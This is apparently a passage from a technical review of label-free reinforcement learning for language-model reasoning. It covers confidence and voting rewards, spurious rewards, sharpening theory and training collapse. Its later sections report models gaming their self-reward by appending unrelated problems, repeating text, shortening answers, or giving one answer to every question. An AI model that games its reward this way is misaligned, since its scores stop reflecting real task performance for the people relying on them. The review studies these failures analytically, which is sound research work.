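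This count covers one model and one benchmark, but the Intuitor results contain similar signs. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K in 58 updates, which is too few to learn arithmetic. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K and both programming benchmarks. Qwen3-14B began at 48.0% on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 79.4% on the much harder MATH500. A model that can solve MATH500 problems can solve grade-school ones, so most of its 38-point gain on GSM8K must come from presenting its answers differently.

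The main difficulty for the Qwen3 models in *No Free Lunch* was finishing within the token limit. In one printed example, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct value of a product of sines, then checked it by other methods until it reached the limit of 3,072 tokens without boxing an answer. After 40 updates with the low-entropy reward, it solved the same problem and gave the answer well within the limit. Such cases probably account for a good part of Qwen3-4B's 20-point gain. On the easier GSM8K, that model improved by only 3.8 points at its best.

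Learning to finish an answer and follow a format makes a base model more useful, but there are easier ways to achieve this than confidence rewards, such as instruction tuning, a few worked examples in the prompt, or a reward for the format itself. The value of confidence rewards therefore depends on what they add beyond these skills. They added about five points on average for a 7B model trained on the test questions in the RENT experiments, and nothing for Qwen2.5-3B in Zhang and colleagues' count.

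### Rewards with no information in them

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how bad a reward can be and still raise accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 updates on a separate set of mathematics problems, using each of five rewards in turn. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, and by 27.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a majority vote taken once before training. It rose by 13.8 points when they rewarded any boxed answer. It rose by 24.1 points when they trained only on questions where the majority vote was wrong and rewarded those wrong answers. When they assigned each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss, accuracy rose by 21.4 points.

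The random reward raised the model's score in this evaluation from 49.4% to 70.8%. Agarwal and colleagues' low-entropy reward took the same model to the same score. The exact match is a coincidence, since the data, length of training and starting score all differed. But because a random reward can also produce a large gain, a result on this model and benchmark can't show that rewarding confidence caused the improvement.

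Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little or got worse with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and that smaller models benefited less. On the 2025 AIME, written after Qwen2.5-Math's training cutoff, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B in the Intuitor set-up. This counts in Intuitor's favour because self-certainty must have carried some information there, although that information could have been more about orderly answers than correct ones.

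Random rewards produce advantages unrelated to the answers, so their effects should cancel on average. To explain why training with them still helps, Shao and colleagues first pointed to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason by writing Python code, which it can't run. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without only 28.0%, and training with any of the rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more. This shift can explain only part of the improvement. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, and even a model that always wrote code would have scored only 60.9%.

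The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to GRPO's clipping. If clipping limits each change to 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.05 stops gaining at 0.06. A token with a probability of 0.90 would reach its upper limit only at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its rise. Both tokens stop falling after a 20% drop. Over many random updates, the tokens that were already likely gain probability, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

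Later work disputes this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, cites a finding that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve with random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. It warns that a model can converge on confident but poor solutions, so controlling entropy can stabilize training but can't replace a reward for correct answers.

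*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 with random rewards from different checkpoints. Two checkpoints changed by different amounts even though they trained on identical answers with identical rewards, so the starting checkpoint matters. The effect of training also depended on whether the prompt contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, even when the rest of the prompt was random tokens. On this account, random rewards make a skill easier to use if the model can already produce it from the prompt.

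Rewarding higher entropy and rewarding lower entropy can both improve a model's math score. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines an earlier report that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only to raise its entropy improved its MATH500 score by about 25%. The *No Free Lunch* results show that lowering entropy improves the same model on the same test. If opposite rewards both help, at least part of the gain can't come from confidence.

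### Memorised tests and low starting scores

Qwen2.5-Math may also have seen the test questions before. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Almost any training might help a model recall what it has memorised, so high scores on MATH-500 are weak evidence of better reasoning in this model.

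*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a paper at the same 2026 conference, reports that minimising entropy on a single unlabelled example for about ten steps brought substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding. The researchers had trained the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data from which they had removed test material, so entropy minimisation is unlikely to work only by recalling test questions. But one example can hardly teach a model mathematics, so the gains must come from abilities it already had.

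Some of those abilities are available without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post from Shao and colleagues' group, reports that replacing the default prompt with an irrelevant one improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4%, nearly as much as 300 updates with random rewards did.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards, reported for untrained models with official or standardised scores. In most of the papers, the reported scores were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under proper evaluation. They attribute the differences to prompts, sampling temperature, length limits and the programs that extract answers, all of which researchers can correct without changing a model's weights.

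Such differences can be large, as in the papers on entropy rewards. Before any training, Prabhudesai and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 49.6% on MATH500, while Agarwal and colleagues measured it at 40.6%. Agarwal and colleagues' best result for this model, after training on verified answers, was 52.0%, only 2.4 points above the score Prabhudesai and colleagues reported before training.

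## Why confidence rewards help at first: sharpening

A reward computed from a model's own probabilities adds no information about which answers are right, so it is not obvious why training on it should raise accuracy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the obstacle to accuracy is computational. A model can give a good response a higher probability than any other and still seldom write it.

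Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, and after B, one continuation has probability 0.9. The four possible responses then have probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.04. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses the likeliest response, which starts with B. Sampling finds it 36% of the time. For long responses, finding the likeliest one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every instance. Computing the probability of a given response is easy. Huang and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" for what underlies this difference in difficulty.

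Sharpening, in their definition, is any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. Their main case uses the log-probability of the whole response under the frozen starting model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards the same model, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(o \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(o \mid q)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

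In the example, $\beta = 1$ squares the probabilities and renormalizes them, which raises the probability of the most likely response from 0.36 to 0.42. With $\beta = 0.1$, that probability rises to 0.79. Once a response has more than half the probability, greedy decoding always produces it.

In reinforcement learning, sharpening happens because the reward selects among responses. Training on the responses without selection is not enough. *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, a 2026 paper on models trained repeatedly on their own text, points out that training a model on exact samples of its own output leaves it unchanged on average. It traces the sharpening in its experiments to two departures from this ideal: dropping unlikely tokens during sampling and training on the same samples twice. With both removed, entropy stayed flat.

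Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 responses per question and kept the most likely one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding less consistently, though every task had at least one model that improved and every model improved on at least one task. They then fine-tuned two models on the selected responses. Relative to greedy decoding, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, by 12% on a logic task and by 2% on GSM8K, and by 9% for Mistral-7B on MATH. They had chosen these combinations of model and task because selection worked well on them, and they report the best checkpoint of each run, so typical gains are probably smaller.

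Selecting the most likely response sometimes lowered accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was too weak on some tasks for its probabilities to be a useful guide. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's most likely responses were short and left out the reasoning.

Sharpening by sampling is also limited by what Huang and colleagues call coverage. The number of samples needed grows with the average of $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(o^*)$, where $o^*$ is the most likely response to a question. If that response has a probability of one in a million, finding it takes about a million samples. Huang and colleagues prove that deliberate exploration can avoid the need for so many samples for some classes of model, but GRPO with a confidence reward has no exploration step of this kind.

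### How a majority grows

He and colleagues apply the same reasoning to majority voting. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy at round $k$ and $r(o)$ the vote reward, which is 1 or 0. If the reward stays fixed and the KL penalty refers to $\pi_k$, the objective can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}[r(o)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(o) = \frac{\pi_k(o)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}}{Z}$$

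where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand side is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Every response with the majority answer is therefore multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling, and the others by 1. If $p$ is the total probability of the majority answer, its odds become

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Take a factor of 2 and a majority answer that starts at 0.40, with a rival at 0.30 and the remaining 0.30 spread over other answers. Repeating the step three times, each time from the new policy, gives these shares:

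| Round | Majority answer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

Sharpening shifts probability toward the majority answer whether or not that answer is right. If it is right, accuracy on the question rises from 0.40 to 0.84. If the rival answer is right, accuracy falls from 0.30 to 0.08. The gain is twice the loss, so even a reward that often favors the wrong answer raises average accuracy over a set of such questions, as long as the majority is right on more than a third of them.

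The calculation also implies a ceiling on accuracy. If every majority keeps growing, accuracy moves from the model's initial average on single answers to the share of questions where its initial majority was right. Training to that point raises accuracy only if the initial majorities are right more often than single answers are. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on MATH under both voting and self-certainty, even though the rewards rose. Performance stayed stable only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a maths-specialised model, and only with voting.

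### What the theorem assumes

He and colleagues give a theorem for this process, which states that the majority answer's share converges to 1 geometrically, with the remaining gap multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round. The conditions given in the main text are that the majority answer never changes and that its share increases at every step.

The share can increase every round without converging to 1. For example, the sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, in which each increase is half the previous one, keeps rising but never passes 0.60. To guarantee convergence to 1, the proof in the appendix requires each update to cover a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance to that round's optimum, with $\eta_k$ staying above some fixed positive minimum.

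The stated rate requires still more, because it holds only if every update reaches the optimum, and even then only in the limit. In the table, the gap to 1 shrinks by factors of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58, and only later approaches 0.5. If each update covered a tenth of the distance, the factor would approach 0.95. (The appendix also bounds the gap by its limiting factor from the outset, which the table contradicts, but a weaker bound is enough for convergence.)

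Ordinary gradient updates may not satisfy the stronger condition. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the case of two possible answers and three samples per update. If one answer has probability $p$, the average push on its log-odds is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half, so the leading answer gains. But it peaks at about 0.096 when $p$ is 0.79 and falls to 0.010 when $p$ is 0.99. The fraction $\eta_k$ therefore shrinks towards zero. In this model the share still approaches 1, but the gap eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of updates, which is much slower than geometric convergence.

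A stable majority is also a strong assumption when groups are small. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the less common answer wins a seven-sample vote about 29% of the time. He et al. checked both conditions by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The winning answers started with shares of 7% to 15% and reached 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps, and none lost its lead. This is good evidence that voting concentrates a model's answers when it trains on a single problem, but weaker evidence that majorities are stable in their usual runs, which use eight samples and thousands of problems.

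In the theorem, the reference model is also replaced at every round, so the factors multiply. GRPO usually keeps the reference fixed. With a fixed reference and a stable majority, the factor applies only once at the optimum, so the share in the example would level off at 0.57.

In practice the difference is small because the usual KL weights are small. At $\beta = 0.005$, the weight Zhao and colleagues used for Intuitor, the factor for a reward of 1 is $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. Applying it once puts the optimal share close to 1 for any answer the model samples. GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing by the standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for a reward of 0 or 1. A fixed reference would keep the share moderate only if the weight were hundreds of times larger. Most of He and colleagues' own runs have no KL penalty, and so no $\beta$. In those runs, the learning rate and the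 number of updates determine how far the model moves.

In the limit, the final answer becomes certain, but the model could still reach it in many ways. The formula multiplies the probability of every response with the winning answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. He and colleagues call this limit a "deterministic policy", which makes it sound more extreme than it is.

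### Self-certainty and entropy

The theorem covers only voting. For other rewards, He and colleagues give a proof sketch that requires the likelier of two responses to earn the higher reward. Raw sequence probability meets this requirement by definition. Mean log-probability meets it only for responses of equal length, since a long response can have a low total probability but a high average per token.

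They acknowledge that self-certainty lacks the property and say that it needs a separate analysis. They include token entropy in the sketch, but it lacks the property too. For example, two responses may differ only in their last token, which the model gives a probability of 0.70 in one and 0.28 in the other. Neither score depends on which token the model sampled, so both responses earn the same reward, although one is two and a half times as likely as the other.

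Their abstract claims that all intrinsic methods sharpen the initial distribution, but they prove this only for voting, under the conditions above, and argue it for the rest. Training on self-certainty favours responses with high self-certainty, which is sharpening in Huang and colleagues' broad sense. But those may not be the responses the model wrote most often, so this training can take a model further from its initial preferences than voting would.

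### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. tested this more directly on individual problems. They picked 25 MATH500 problems at random and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each, for 100 epochs with eight samples per update. The reward was the mean log-probability of the response. They tracked the greedy decoding answer as a sign of the model's preference.

In 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. In the other three it flipped, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong, for a net gain of one problem. Training clearly tended to strengthen the answer the model already gave, though with so few problems the true rate of flips could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

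The flips depended on which sample earned the highest reward. On the two corrected problems, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-scoring sample was usually right. On the third problem, the highest-scoring sample alternated between right and wrong. This fits Huang and colleagues' account, since greedy decoding can miss a response that the model scores higher as a whole. On the two corrected problems, training led greedy decoding to produce an answer that the model already scored well.

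He et al. then chose six problems on which the highest-scoring sample was usually wrong, and again trained on each one alone. They tested the trained models on two other problems that the starting model got wrong. The trained models solved both, even though training had reinforced errors on the problem it used.

The result is striking, but the experiment's design is weak. In the earlier experiment, training on the same two test problems had already corrected the model's answers to them, so they were known to be easy to correct. There was also no comparison with a random reward, which might have corrected them too. A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. He et al. selected 32 training questions for which the most common of 64 sampled answers was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. Majority voting on these questions almost never produced a correct label, yet training on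 them improved scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

### Why wrong labels can help other problems

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain such gains by noting that all questions share the same weights. Each update sums the gradients from a batch of questions, and in their measurements, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question and does harm mainly if many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

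Researchers compared the update from votes with the update from an answer key on the same responses by measuring the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions. Even two updates from the answer key differ if they use different questions, and for Qwen3-4B-Base their cosine was 0.61. The cosine between a vote-based update and a key-based one was nearly the same, at 0.60. After correction for sampling noise, the estimated cosine between voting and the key was between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models tested.

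Label errors with a common cause harm the update more than random errors do. Flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length destroyed it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the vote-based update still improved expected accuracy on 82% of them.

The near-perfect agreement was measured without some of the questions on which voting is most likely to mislead. Wilson and colleagues had to exclude questions whose responses were all right or all wrong, because an answer key gives no update on them. When every response is wrong, voting can still reward a wrong answer. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the exclusion removed 92 of 256 questions.

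Confidence rewards benefit less from this cancellation. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards favouring confident responses gave updates that measurably deviated from the direction the answer key would give, because such a preference pushes the same way on every question. Cancellation also can't explain He and colleagues' runs on a single problem, since there were no other questions to offset a wrong update. A general change in how the model writes, such as following the format more reliably, is a more likely cause of those results.

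### New abilities or existing ones

A model uses the same weights for every problem, so the ceiling from the single-problem theory need not hold. In tests by He and colleagues, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's majority vote over 1,024 samples was right 37.3% of the time. After training on votes, the model's single answers were right 48.9% of the time. For the 7B model, the figures were 50.8% and 68.1%. They give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but Zuo and colleagues reported only 40.2% for the trained 7B model on that benchmark, so the figures may come from another test. Whichever test it was, accuracy could exceed that of the initial vote only if training changed some majorities from wrong to right, which the theorem's first assumption rules out.

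He et al. conclude that voting improves capabilities, which seems to conflict with their claim elsewhere in the paper that intrinsic rewards amplify preferences instead of discovering knowledge. Both can be true if training makes a method the model already uses on some problems more common on others. That would correct wrong majority answers without giving the model new abilities. Wilson et al. observed this kind of transfer on problems outside the training set, where wrong majorities became right at about three times the rate expected from resampling alone. Training with the answer key still ended with more correct majorities than voting, which mainly made single answers more reliable.

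Researchers often test for new abilities with pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training only concentrates probability, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large $k$ stays level or falls, because the model tries fewer different solutions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this pattern for Qwen3-14B trained with verified rewards, with pass@1 rising by 2.1 points and pass@64 falling from 0.667 to 0.633. The fall may be a single problem, since those values match 20 and 19 problems out of 30. Still, the result suggests that sharpening can also occur with verified rewards.

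*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports evidence in the other direction. It trains a model on its own consensus by distillation instead of reinforcement learning. After Qwen3-4B was trained on the test questions without their answers, its pass@32 rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 16.7 on AIME 2025, or three and five more problems if each test has the usual 30. Pass@32 did not change on GPQA or MATH500. Among problems the untrained model had never solved in its recorded attempts, pass@32 reached 33.3%. On a new set of 64 attempts per problem, the trained model had a higher pass@$k$ than the untrained model at every $k$.

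This counts against the view that self-training always narrows what a model can solve, but it doesn't establish that the model gained a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 3% chance of solving it within 32, so the problem will usually look unsolvable. If training raises the rate to one in ten, 32 attempts will almost always include a correct answer. Neither experiment used a confidence reward, so neither shows directly how rewarding self-certainty or low entropy affects pass@k.

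## How self-rewards are exploited and collapse, and what delays it

A confidence reward scores the whole response, including any text unrelated to the question. Zhao and colleagues saw a model exploit this when they compared two sources of self-certainty scores. In one run, a frozen copy of the base model scored the answers, and in the other, the model in training scored its own, as in their main experiments. Each update used 224 answers, a quarter of the usual number.

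With the frozen scorer, the model began appending another problem and its solution to its answer around the 100th update. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so a long stretch of predictable text raises the score of the whole response. Responses suddenly became much longer, and validation accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable with the updated scorer.

Online scoring, in which the scorer changes along with the model, does not always prevent reward exploitation, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that it does. In their own first run with Qwen2.5-7B, the model scored its own answers and still drifted into unrelated problems and collapsed. A fixed scorer is probably easier to exploit, because a trick that works once keeps working, but a solved problem at the end of an answer should be predictable to the updated model too.

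They also report that self-certainty separated correct from incorrect MATH500 answers better after online training than after training with the answer key. This test pools answers to different problems, so part of the separation may come from differences in problem difficulty. Jin and colleagues found the reverse in a distilled model trained on programming problems.

Other runs with online scores count more directly against the claim that online scoring prevents exploitation. It stopped one trick in one pair of runs, but in the *No Free Lunch* experiments, accuracy usually began to fall after about 20 updates. Zhang and colleagues also saw some runs break down completely, with extremely large gradients and a sudden drop in response length. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often introduce a correction or a reason, became rarer during training. Zhang and colleagues believe this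 explains the later decline, but their counts show only that the two happened together.

### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

He et al. compared five intrinsic rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each one on DAPO-17k, a set of roughly 17,000 competition-style problems. They tuned the settings for each reward separately and tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

Rewarding raw sequence probability, which favours short text, led to very short answers. Rewarding low token entropy or high mean log-probability led to repetition, because repeated text is predictable and so improves both averages.

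Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowly and had not collapsed after one pass through the data. Voting rewards only the final answer, so predictable wording does not increase the reward. For self-certainty, He and colleagues suggest that comparing with the uniform distribution is "less aggressive" than maximising probability directly, but this explanation is vague. More concretely, padding may have increased the reward less, since self-certainty did not rise with length in Kang and colleagues' selection experiments.

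He and colleagues expect that normalising sequence probability by length would reduce its bias towards short answers. It probably would, but the logarithm of the length-normalised probability is the mean log-probability, which failed in the same comparison because it led to repetition. The change would therefore replace short answers with repetitive ones.

The ranking of the rewards may not hold in other settings. In *No Free Lunch*, rewarding low token entropy worked far better than rewarding self-certainty on Qwen3-1.7B over 80 updates. The two papers used different training problems and settings, so neither result shows which reward generally lasts longest.

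He and colleagues also compared rewards from voting with rewards from an answer key over a longer run. At first, the model trained with voting matched or outperformed the one trained with the key on all three benchmarks. Later, the vote reward kept rising while benchmark accuracy fell, as did reward accuracy, the share of rewards that agree with those from an answer key. They then varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem across the five rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

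This is good evidence that tuning can delay this model's collapse without preventing it. The claim that collapse is inevitable goes beyond the results. In another experiment in the same paper, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 for the whole run, while the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by step 200.

### One answer for every problem

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) kept training with voting as the reward even after performance collapsed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 problems per update and 32 answers per problem, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. When they trained on 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems, voting reached about the same peak accuracy as an answer key. On DAPO's 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked between 400 and 600 steps and then fell, while a model trained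 with the key kept improving. Accuracy also fell when they trained on MATH for more than two passes.

At 16 problems per step, the peak on DAPO came within the first 9,600 problems. The model had not yet seen any problem twice, so memorising particular questions can't have caused this collapse.

As accuracy fell, the vote reward and the divergence from the starting model both jumped, because the model was writing almost random tokens and then giving the same final answer to nearly every prompt. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy for a voting reward, since identical answers always agree.

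A collapsed model can still reason correctly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of voting on science questions. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model derived the right formula. In both cases it then gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward. The developers of CoVo had warned about this failure.

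Once a model has reached this state, rewards from voting can't get it out. All the answers in each group agree, so every advantage under GRPO is zero, and only a KL penalty could still pull the model back towards its starting point.

Wrong labels contribute to collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 base models on DAPO problems, using votes as labels, and found that the labels became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply. When they removed the problems with wrong labels from the update, training stayed stable. Identifying those problems required an answer key, so the result helps explain collapse but doesn't offer a way to prevent it when the answers are unknown.

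This is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that votes and an answer key push the weights in nearly the same direction, because errors cancel only if they differ from problem to problem. If more and more of the wrong answers are the same answer, the updates reinforce one another.

### More problems, less stability

The theory of sharpening on a single problem can't explain why a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. Something must also make its answers to different problems converge.

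He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with voting on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 DAPO problems. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems, so the model met each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the model exploited the reward with 512 or more. Across three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

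He and colleagues propose that training on a small set changes the model only locally. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached just 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. However, they measured it on the training problems, so it doesn't show how much the model changed elsewhere. The small divergence also has a simpler explanation. On the 32-problem set, the answers quickly became almost unanimous, and a unanimous group produces no advantages, so training largely stopped by itself.

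The limit on safe training set size, somewhere between 128 and 512 questions, probably depends on the model and the length of training. Zuo and colleagues reported large gains from training several models on the 500 questions of MATH-500, although that set is close to the unsafe size of 512.

### A direction shared by all problems

Ding explains the effect of dataset size as a race between the model's growing certainty in its answer to each problem and a growing bias common to all problems. A larger dataset slows the first but not the second.

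The model has $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. Let $z$ be the log-odds of plus and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ its probability. With $K = 3$ sampled answers per problem, the average push on $z$ follows the formula from Ding's single-problem analysis:

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is strongest at $z^* = 1.317$, where it equals $F^* = 0.096$.

Because all problems share the network's weights, Ding writes the log-odds of problem $i$ as

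$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The term $u_i$ is specific to problem $i$, while all problems share $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each one. In a language model, $v$ might be a preference for a particular number or answer format.

Suppose half the problems favour plus with log-odds $a$, and the other half favour minus with the same log-odds. Their pushes on $v$ cancel. If sampling noise then shifts every problem towards plus by a small amount $w$, the model becomes more confident on the plus problems, which push harder, and less confident on the minus problems, which push less. The net push moves $v$ further towards plus. This feedback lasts while $a$ is below 1.317. Above that value, a problem pushes less as the model becomes more confident on it, and the shift dies away.

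If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ counts the updates, the two processes follow

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N} F(a), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \eta \lambda^2 F'(a)\, w$$

Here $F'$ is the slope of $F$. The factor $1/N$ appears only in the first equation, because a given problem is in few of the batches when there are many problems, while every batch moves $v$. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

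$$\frac{d \ln w}{da} = \lambda^2 N\, \frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}$$

Integrating from the initial confidence $a$ up to $z^*$ shows that the common shift grows by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$, with $\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln[F^*/F(a)]$. If the shift starts at a small size $\delta$, it takes over when $\delta e^{\Lambda}$ is about 1. This gives a critical number of problems:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

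For $a = 0.5$, the preferred answer has a probability of 0.62 and $F(a)$ is 0.058, so $\ln[F^*/F(a)]$ is 0.514. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the critical number is $4.61/(0.01 \times 0.514)$, or about 900 problems. The critical number is much higher for a more confident starting model, and the same formula gives about 8,000 for $a = 1$, a probability of 0.73.

In Ding's simulations, the threshold was about 536 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$. Part of the difference from the formula arises because a shift smaller than 1 can flip the minority problems. The noise in the simulations also corresponded to a $\delta$ nearer 0.02. The formula is therefore a guide to the order of magnitude.

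The simulated runs resemble the collapse of language models. Initially, the majority answer was right for 80% of problems. Above the threshold, the vote reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. Below it, accuracy stayed near its starting level. The threshold fell roughly with the square of $\lambda$, as the formula requires. Raising the batch size from 8 to 128 only about doubled the threshold, from 355 to 765.

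Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network trained briefly with labels, then with votes alone. Collapse was more common when there were more problems and when the starting model was less confident. A second version of the network reversed its answer whenever the two halves of the input were swapped, which removed the shared direction. This version never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added a shared bias to it. This is the best evidence for the mechanism because the experiment changes the supposed cause directly.

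The numerical predictions were less accurate. Forecasts from the initial network correctly predicted whether collapse would occur in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that the theory classed as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The errors arose partly because the formula treats the links between problems as fixed, although they change during training.

Ding did not test a pretrained language model. Nobody has measured $\lambda$, $a$ or $\delta$ for the models in He and colleagues' experiments, and the threshold could be almost anywhere depending on their values. The theory does give a reason why adding data can make voting less stable. It covers only agreement rewards, so it doesn't explain the repetition and very short answers that token-level rewards produce.

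It also suggests a remedy, a bonus for varying the answers across problems. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse. In the Transformer, the bonus kept plus and minus in balance, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned another rule, unrelated to the task, that gave both answers equally often.

### Small sets and early stopping

The simplest precaution is to train on few problems. Test-time training often does this anyway, because it uses only the test questions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with votes on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Accuracy on those problems rose and levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved. When they trained on DAPO-17k with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell, as before.

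He and colleagues call test-time training a safe application. It seems safe from collapse, at least for runs of this length, but it can still make a model certain of wrong answers to the questions its user cares about. In the earlier experiment on 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong, agreement kept growing even though none of the votes was right after the first 100 steps.

Early stopping works with larger sets. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small validation set with known answers to see when accuracy peaks. On DAPO, the best voting checkpoint reached about 75% of the final performance of training with the answer key. Labelling a small validation set takes far less work than labelling every problem, but it means the method still needs some labels. The sudden rises in reward and KL divergence could signal collapse without labels, but in the runs that Shafayat and colleagues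 describe, they coincided with the drop in accuracy. A developer relying on them would have to return to an earlier checkpoint and guess which one was best.

### A second view from the same model

*Co-rewarding* is meant to make collapse harder. One version takes its labels from a rephrased question, and another takes them from a slowly changing copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues also tested a third version that combines the two. The copy answers both the original and the rephrased question, and its majority answer to each is used to score the model's answers to the other.

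Their validation curves stay stable, while those for self-certainty, entropy and ordinary voting decline. The benefit to final accuracy is less consistent. After training on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 54.1% on AMC with the combined version, 49.1% with ordinary voting and 54.2% with the answer key. On AIME 2024, it scored 13.3% with the combined version and 15.8% with ordinary voting, a difference of less than one problem out of 30.

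Neither change removes the solution that Shafayat and colleagues observed. A model that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to every rephrasing, and the slow copy will eventually do the same. Zhang and colleagues claim only to make such solutions harder to reach. The slow copy should help more against a sudden change than against a gradual drift, because its votes still reflect the earlier model for a while.

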